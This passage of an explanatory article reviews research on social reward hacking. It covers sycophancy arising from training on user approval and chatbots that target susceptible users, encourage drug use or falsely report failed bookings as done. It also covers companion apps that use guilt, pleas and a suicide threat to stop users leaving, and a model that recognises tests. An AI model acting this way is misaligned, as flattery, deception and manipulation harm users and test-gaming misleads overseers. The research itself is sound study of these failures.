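# Social reward hacking and the case for socioaffective alignment

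## What social reward hacking means

Social reward hacking occurs when an AI system uses social and relational cues, such as flattery, warmth or a show of hurt feelings, to gain short-term reward in a way that harms the user's long-term well-being. The reward may be a good rating, a longer conversation or a personal disclosure. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues introduced the term in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), as part of a wider argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. They proposed the name socioaffective alignment for aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the relationship changes those goals and the person's judgement.

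The paper has five authors: Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, and Bertie Vidgen of the company Contextual AI. Kirk and Summerfield also worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The preprint appeared on 4 February 2025, and the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* published the paper that May. The paper makes a conceptual argument that draws on earlier work in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety. It reports no experiment, so its claims about long relationships with AI are largely predictions.

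Many people already use AI as a companion, one of the uses that raises concern about social reward hacking. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI this way, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. The argument also covers general assistants and AI systems in professional roles, which people use without seeking companionship.

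### Rewards, and how systems hack them

Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference-based training, usually in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher with the reward model. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. The judgements mostly concern single responses, and a rater who has just read a comforting answer cannot report how a year of such answers would turn out.

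Any such measure is open to reward hacking, which means scoring well on it in a way the designers did not want. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for clearing up mess and learns to knock over vases so that it has more to clear. They credit this to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), but it combines two separate examples from that paper. In one, the robot breaks a vase that is in its way, because the reward takes no account of vases. In the other, the robot creates more work for itself, which is reward hacking because it earns reward by causing the damage. Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximises the objective and "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

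A more exact test appears in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which sets a true reward beside a proxy, the simplified measure that the system actually maximises. For a robot choosing which rooms of a house to clean, the proxy is hackable exactly when there are two sets of rooms, S₁ and S₂, that the two measures rank in opposite order:

J_true(S₁) > J_true(S₂), while J_proxy(S₁) < J_proxy(S₂).

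Here J is the total reward for the rooms cleaned. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen alone (3) is worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom together (2.5), so a robot that follows a proxy ranking the pair above the kitchen will clean the wrong rooms.

The same test applies to conversations. If telling someone honestly about a flaw in their business plan would help them more than praise, but praise would get the higher rating, then the rating is a hackable proxy. Experiments on sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or praise) investigate whether training actually exploits this gap. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that reward hacking generally increases with stronger optimisation against an imperfect proxy.

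### The parts of the definition

Kirk and colleagues combine reward hacking with social engineering, the security term for a scammer building up trust to get private information or money. Their example is romance fraud. Social reward hacking likewise works through social and relational cues, which shape what the user wants and how the user sees the AI. A video feed that keeps people scrolling may well harm them, but it falls outside the definition unless it uses such cues to influence them.

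The rewards on the list enter a system's objective in different ways. Preference-based training uses ratings directly. Longer conversations and personal disclosures count only if a developer rewards the system for them or keeps the versions of a product that produce more of them. A chatbot that draws out secrets is therefore reward hacking only if disclosure counts toward its objective.

Harm to the user's long-term psychological well-being is by far the hardest part of social reward hacking to establish. It requires measuring well-being over weeks or months and comparing it with how the person would have fared otherwise. Warmth that earns a high rating and also benefits the user is not social reward hacking, but the two can look identical in a single transcript.

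Kirk and colleagues cite sycophancy and the use of emotional tactics to stop a user from leaving as existing cases of social reward hacking. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have directly urged users not to delete it. The researchers consider this a breach of corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify a system or shut it down without resistance from it. They add that users' attachment can help a system avoid termination even if it doesn't plead with them. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak after changes to content policy, distress during routine maintenance, and grief when a service closed. These reports are weaker evidence than the Replika messages, because grief at a closure is a sign of attachment but doesn't show whether the system gained any reward by producing that attachment or whether the attachment left users worse off.

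Denton and colleagues use a broader term, "alignment myopia", for every case in which short-term feedback hides a long-term harm, whether or not flattery or intimacy is involved. One example is a student who gets correct answers but learns nothing. Social reward hacking covers only the cases in which the system works through the user's social instincts.

### Why people respond socially to machines

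Those instincts are easy to trigger. Kirk and colleagues point out that the brain's reward system reacts to being liked and understood much as it reacts to material gain. People can respond this way to a machine even when they know it is one, and even when it is simple. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using simple preprogrammed rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

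Clifford Nass and other researchers developed computers-are-social-actors theory in the 1990s to explain why people respond socially to computers, and Kirk and colleagues take two conditions from it. The technology must give social cues, which can be as simple as a greeting, a joke or a robot's facial expression. It must also have perceived agency, meaning that people see it as the source of a communication rather than a channel to someone else. A mobile phone doesn't meet the second condition. People in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but they use them to communicate with other people. Recommendation algorithms draw on a great deal of information about their users' tastes, but most users feel no bond with them. A language model that keeps up a consistent persona easily meets both conditions.

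Nass's own experiments are relevant here because participants preferred computers that matched their personality, that became more like them over time, and that flattered them. But most research of this kind uses single sessions, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. It can explain why a conversation with a machine feels social, but little about what happens by the hundredth conversation.

The paper borrows three features from the social psychology of human couples and friends to distinguish a relationship from a conversation. Interdependence means that what each party does affects how things turn out for the other. Irreplaceability means that the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place. Continuity means that earlier exchanges influence later ones. On this account, the user's perception of these features is what matters, and whether the AI feels anything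 in return is largely irrelevant.

When they wrote, a typical chat session began with little memory of the last and so lacked all three. They predicted that two trends would supply them. The first is personalisation. A system that remembers its user offers continuity, and its knowledge of that person makes it hard to replace. The second is the growing ability of AI systems to carry out tasks for the user, which adds practical dependence to the emotional kind. Evidence for the first part of this prediction is mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a later trial involving four of the same five researchers, found that giving a chatbot memory of earlier conversations had mostly null effects.

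### A target that moves

The central thesis of the socioaffective paper is that nobody can tell whether an AI system is properly aligned without studying how it affects its user's psychology and behaviour over time. Kirk and colleagues divide alignment into specifying what the person wants, which they call the reward function, and using the person's feedback, which they call the reward signal, to check whether the AI delivers it. (Engineers normally use "reward function" to mean the rule that assigns the scores.) Traditional research has treated the person's wants as stable, settled in advance and independent of the interaction, but a close relationship with the AI can change both the wants and the feedback at once.

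Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city uses a chatbot to practise small talk because he wants to make friends. Some months later, the chatbot's company is what he looks forward to in the evening, so his reward function has changed. He has also grown fond of it and rates its advice more generously than he would rate the same advice from a stranger, so the reward signal has changed too. The system satisfies his present wishes but has failed the ones he started with, and a developer reading his ratings would see only that he is satisfied.

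The cleaning robot's owner can more easily tell that something has gone wrong, because she still wants her vase whole and can see the pieces on the floor. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that reward hacking is a worse problem when a human is part of the reward mechanism, since the system then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They thought this form particularly difficult to avoid. One defence they suggest is to train a reward function in advance and hold it fixed, but the system then learns nothing further about what people want. That is a serious drawback in a companion or an assistant, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system tied to their old wishes would serve them badly. Kirk and colleagues concede that distinguishing legitimate change from undue influence remains hard in practice.

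The idea that technology can shift preferences is already familiar from recommendation systems. The new claim is that emotional attachment amplifies the effect. This claim relies on studies of human relationships, in which people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. It is plausible that the same holds for AI, but the argument extends these findings by analogy.

Socioaffective alignment focuses on one person and one AI system. The conflicts it addresses lie within the person, for instance between present and future selves, the first of three dilemmas that Kirk and colleagues set out. Sociotechnical research on AI covers institutions, market power, culture and historic inequality, and typically deals with conflicts between groups of people over whose values a system represents and who loses when interests collide. Kirk and colleagues regard the two levels as complementary.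 They compare them with workplace safety and aviation, where investigators study the operator's attention and decisions as well as the organisation around the operator. The two levels are also connected, because a company usually decides what the individual system rewards.

### The word "hacking"

In AI safety, "reward hacking" refers to a system exploiting its reward. Kirk and colleagues also mean the hacking of a person's mind. They open with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and described the experience as having one's mind hacked. They add that "hacking" need not imply an adversary, and that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

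But they apply the same analysis to intended effects. They warn of "dark AI", systems whose makers deliberately use subtle social cues to leave people open to manipulation, similar to the "dark patterns" in app interfaces that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that the companion industry already does this, and that some products are designed to deepen users' dependence, often at the expense of their well-being.

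Deliberate design of this sort is not reward hacking by the strict definition, which requires the measure being rewarded to diverge from the designer's aim. Suppose a firm wants a helpful assistant, trains it on ratings and ends up with a flatterer. That is reward hacking, because the ratings rewarded something other than helpfulness, and the firm's own engineers would call the result a fault. Now suppose a firm wants long sessions because they sell subscriptions, so it rewards its AI companion for session length and gets one that begs users to stay. The companion does what the firm wants but harms the customer, which makes the problem a conflict of interest rather than a malfunction.

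Kirk and colleagues can include both firms because their definition quietly changes the standard. Amodei and colleagues judge a system against the designer's intent. The definition of social reward hacking leaves intent out and judges the system against the user's long-term well-being. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, use a label that fits this standard better. In their simulation loneliness drifts over time and repeated short-term comfort adds to a store of harm; agents trained on engagement learn to give immediate relief and leave the underlying loneliness as it was. "Misalignment" carries no suggestion of a trick. (The simulation itself can only illustrate the logic, since its makers wrote the harm of repeated comfort into the rules.)

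Even the broader standard leaves out some ways an AI system can reduce a person's control over future choices. According to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), this can happen even when the system's rewards match the person's true utility, because its recommendations change what the person goes on to prefer. The system doesn't have to hack anything or put short-term reward ahead of well-being.

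Because the paper treats accidental and deliberate cases together, researchers can apply its concept from outside a company. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed 1,200 real farewells on the most-downloaded companion apps, looking for emotional messages sent just as the user says goodbye. A developer might have written such a message, or it could result from training on session length or from an unplanned tendency of the underlying model, and the transcript alone cannot show which. A definition based on effects lets researchers study these messages without the company records they would need to establish intent. An experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* takes a similar approach, testing whether people stay out of enjoyment or out of curiosity, guilt or anger, and treating longer engagement without more enjoyment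 as a sign of manipulation. Intent can also change, since accidental flattery becomes deliberate if a firm discovers that it keeps customers longer and leaves it in place.

The broad definition is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because it covers firms with different aims. The firm that doesn't want its model to flatter users needs a better measure of what helps them, and has every reason to adopt one. The firm that profits from long sessions already has the measure it wants, and better training methods would only help it make sessions longer.

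## How training on user approval produces flattery

Accidental flattery requires only a model whose replies vary, users who mildly prefer agreement, and a training method that makes approved replies more common.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should send her sister an angry message. Many people ask similar questions, and because the chatbot picks its words partly at random, some get a reply that questions the plan and others get one that takes their side. Some of them rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer adjusts the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, then releases the new version and collects ratings again.

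Even a weak preference for agreement compounds over repeated rounds of training. Suppose one reply in ten takes the user's side at first, and users approve 60% of these replies and 50% of the others. If each round of training reproduces the mix of approved replies, the odds that a reply takes the user's side start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, each round. After 12 rounds about half of all replies take the user's side, and after 20 rounds about four in five do. Commercial training is more complicated because developers combine approval with other signals that can limit this effect.

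The harm comes later, and the developer has no record of it. If the sister stops calling that spring, the developer's data still contain the thumbs-up from a few minutes after the reply. The woman might come to regret the message and think worse of the chatbot, but any thumbs-down she gives then will count against whatever reply is on her screen, so training still treats the original advice as a success.

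### Finding the susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of the loop. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it over several rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and fell into four settings:

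- In the therapy setting, users told the chatbot about an urge such as drug use, theft or violence, and approved of replies that encouraged it.
- In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.
- In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
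- In the political setting, users asked questions whose wording gave away their opinions.

The Llama model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. The same training also made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

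For these first results, the researchers assumed that every user would reward such replies, which is hard to believe of people seeking therapy. They therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because each group gets the reply it approves of. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so the model could evidently use other differences between the groups.

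Paid raters are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so training can exploit only weaknesses that raters share, whereas users reveal much about themselves as they talk. Targeting also makes the damage hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The safeguards researchers added to the training helped only partly.

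The main limit of the experiment is that language models played the users, and the researchers' instructions determined what those users would like. The experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but they argue from the 2% result that the danger exists as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. Repeating the experiment with real people would mean releasing successive versions of a manipulative model to them, which would be expensive and hard to justify.

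### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI's fullest account of what happened is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

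OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive response from users. It had therefore used user approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. Such a trial is unlikely to catch flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered will report that the model has improved.

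OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

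This diagnosis is close to the argument that Kirk and colleagues had published in February. It also fits the strict meaning of reward hacking, since OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and the training produced it anyway. But the episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said each change may have contributed, and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the rest.

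### What real users reward

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward replies that harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026; preprint October 2025).

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The prompts included 3,027 ordinary requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum's readers had judged that all of these posters had. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. (This appears to be a gap in percentage points,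 since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.) The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. In one case highlighted by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The person who wrote the top reply said visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

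In the live-chat experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. In half the conditions, the model endorsed the participant's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and in the other half it disapproved. Participants who talked to the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right than the others, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's replies about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

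The last two figures are crucial to the argument about social reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer the model that makes them less willing to mend a relationship, so a developer who follows users' ratings more closely will make the problem worse. If people disliked flattery, training on their approval would tend to remove it. On this evidence, ratings may well be a hackable proxy for users' interests. People also intend to return to the flattering model, which puts the same pressure on a firm that never trains on ratings but keeps whichever version brings more customers back.

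Users also can't easily correct the signal, because many don't recognise the flattery. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a separate experiment, some participants read that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much.

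Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as endorsement. Part of the difference may therefore come from participants' dislike of a model that criticised them. This matters less for the feedback loop than for the size of the harm, since a training process that compares endorsement with criticism will favour endorsement whether users liked the endorsement or disliked the criticism.

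It is harder to show that the flattered participants were worse off. Some of them may have been in the right, in which case feeling so did them no harm. The researchers addressed this in two further experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in disputes as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in these experiments. Endorsement raised participants' sense of being in the right by 62% in one and 43% in the other, and reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. All of these measurements were taken straight after participants had read a reply or finished a single conversation, so they establish short-term harm to judgement, whereas social reward hacking is defined by its effect on long-term well-being.

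### Flattery as a side effect of warmth

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, human-like endorsement changed people's judgement of the dispute no more than a neutral, machine-like one, which suggests that the agreement caused the change. But training a model to sound warmer may also change how often it agrees.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, examined this in five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about medicine, general knowledge,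 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the warm models about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points, so the models were least reliable with people who might most need a straight answer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had died in Berlin. The warm model replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents supported the idea.

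Several checks suggest that warmth is the cause. When three of the models were trained on cold, terse rewrites of the same replies, they performed about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in Llama-8b's knowledge score, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable overall. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced the same effect, but smaller and less consistently.

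This training did not use anyone's approval, so the experiment does not test the feedback loop itself. It shows another way to produce the same behaviour, since a company that gives its chatbot a friendly personality can also make it agree more with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one reason is that warmth in human writing often goes together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, in which case warmth training would be amplifying a tendency that the feedback loop had already created.

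### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o, so their 49% figure can't be used to estimate the rate in late 2026. Evidence on newer models includes developers' own assessments, such as Anthropic's report that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also erred slightly more often in the other direction, with replies that were excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone. It is not among the strongest models of late 2026.

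Sonnet 5's improvement on the previous model doesn't show how far it still exceeds the human rate of endorsement. The test results also need some caution, because Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its internal workings appear to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects of this on behaviour, but a good score is still weaker evidence of how the model treats real users if it may be able to recognise a test.

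Training can reduce sycophancy on tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Their best method closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, which is at the bottom of the 26% to 96% range that Anthropic reports across the ten failures.

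The method closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback, but only 33.3% on a test that uses Reddit posts to measure whether the model sides with users who are in the wrong. The overall figure is the geometric mean of three tests, which implies a gain of only about 8% on the third, a test of answers to questions. A developer who measured only flattering feedback would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

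The kind of training mattered more than the choice of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. Results improved greatly when the agents could train the model to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself, and the best method first altered the copy's internal activity to suppress sycophancy. For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) likewise reduced sycophancy failures with an automated agent that fine-tunes models.

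A 2-billion-parameter model is a poor basis for predicting what developers can achieve with their largest systems. Chen and colleagues also improved models of 32 and 72 billion parameters when they had agents work on ten problems at once, including sycophancy and emotional reliance. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters especially for a chatbot whose developer keeps training it on user ratings, because each new round rewards agreement again.

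## What relationship-seeking AI does to users over time

The experiments on flattery measured people minutes after a reply or a single conversation, but the case for socioaffective alignment concerns what happens over weeks and months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues have come closest to testing it, in trials first published in December 2025 and later revised. 3,534 UK adults talked to a chatbot whose relationship-seeking the researchers could turn up or down. Relationship-seeking means behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

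### How the trials worked

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model that the researchers controlled with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the words as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which pushes the model's replies in a particular direction when researchers add it to the activations at one layer:

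h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The researchers trained the vector on almost 16,000 pairs of replies, one that invited a bond and one that was distant. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it receives the full vector and becomes strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it avoids a relationship.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can talk a model out of following an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

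The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its sycophancy score from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trials used a somewhat narrower range of λ, but participants with a friendlier chatbot probably still had a more flattering one, so the trials cannot separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five doses between −1 and +1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. The main results compare all participants on positive doses with all those on negative doses. Everyone received a fixed wage, so the trial could measure how they felt about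 the chatbot but not whether they would have kept using it unpaid.

### Liking and wanting

The researchers were looking for a pattern familiar from addiction, in which wanting an experience (the drive to seek it again) no longer matches liking it (the pleasure it gives). A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes long after ceasing to enjoy them.

Participants came to like the relationship-seeking chatbots less over the month. At first, they rated these chatbots 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the end, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people warmed to the reserved versions.

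Wanting, however, did not fade. The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots, and participants' stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher. Among people who had only one session, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on this likelihood a month later.

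These measures capture feelings and intentions, and the researchers did not track whether participants went on to use a companion app. The one behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which would take some unpaid time. A surprisingly high 44% accepted, but the relationship-seeking and reserved groups did not differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

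Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (a combination of well-being, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect within a month is unlikely. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this effect faded over the weeks.

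The trials therefore found no benefit from relationship-seeking, but no clear harm either. They support the claim that a relationship with an AI can change what a person wants, but social reward hacking also requires damage to long-term well-being. The closest evidence of damage was an effect of conversation topic. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the researchers suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. This comparison is weaker because they did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-session groups.

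### The most effective dose

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of +0.5. Participants liked the chatbot less at the full dose, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine put them off. The researchers also scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed contemporary ones at about +0.3 on average. These scores do not cover the models of late 2026, but they suggest that commercial chatbots were already close to the level where appeal and attachment peaked. Training on first impressions would favour a moderately friendly chatbot over an extravagantly affectionate one, and people also became most attached to the moderately friendly kind.

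Kirk, Davidson and colleagues also sorted individual participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Liking fell while wanting rose in 23.0% of people, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 exposed, a gap of about 4 percentage points between the exposed and unexposed groups (roughly 25% against 21%). The estimate was one extra person in 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot against political conversations with a reserved one.

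The pattern is far from a diagnosis, because it depends only on the direction of two trends. A person whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly would count. *When the market asks no price*, an article that treats chatbots as a disruption of people's emotional lives, cites the overall share as direct support for the socioaffective argument. But that share includes people whose chatbots avoided any bond, and most of those who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a reserved chatbot too.

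The effects of memory were mostly null, contrary to the 2025 prediction, even though participants clearly noticed when a chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This may be because a friendly manner had much the same effect as memory, since people whose chatbot remembered nothing still found it more personalised if it was relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions also moved participants 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and after a month raised their belief that AI systems really are conscious by 5 points.

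### Companions that resist a goodbye

The chatbots in these trials had no commercial reason to keep anyone talking, but companion apps often do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* audited how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

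Five of the six apps used emotional tactics in 37.4% of their replies, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so the share across all 1,200 replies was 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. These messages appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six messages, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

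| Companion's answer to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

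The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages people sent; the time they stayed rose at most about sixfold. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the results. In a sample of participants who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the companion's feelings.

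The experiment matters more as evidence that a message can keep people in a chat when they have already decided to leave and are not enjoying themselves than for the extra minute itself, which is trivial. This may matter most for heavy users, because the researchers found that people were more likely to say goodbye explicitly in longer conversations. The tactics are also risky for the companies, because in a further experiment they made participants more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

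In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Only six of the relationships had ended, so the study contains few accounts of leaving. One woman planned to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's emotional farewell made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to leave a companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. A third participant kept returning to an app because its characters looked lifelike.

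The suicide threat came from a character that a user had modelled on a mentally ill character in a book, so the role may explain it as much as any pressure to retain customers does. The link to revenue was clearer in another case, where a companion would block its user after an argument, and she would use up her free messages trying to win the companion back and then have to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences, so these accounts show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

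### How far the corrigibility comparison holds

Kirk and colleagues call a companion's pleas against deletion a breach of corrigibility, which is only partly accurate. Corrigibility in AI safety is mainly about whether the people responsible for a system can correct it. A companion that begs a user to stay does not stop its developer from retraining it or switching it off, and the underlying model keeps running for other customers whether or not that user leaves. The plea instead interferes with the user's control over her own time, much as a gym does when it obstructs cancellations.

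The comparison is stronger where users' attachment makes a company reluctant to change a system. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality is updated. A company that expects this reaction might delay a change that would make the product safer, but this remains a prediction. In the month-long trial, the researchers created a similar situation when they announced that the servers would shut down, but they asked participants how they felt, not whether they would oppose the decision.

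### Conflicting evidence on loneliness

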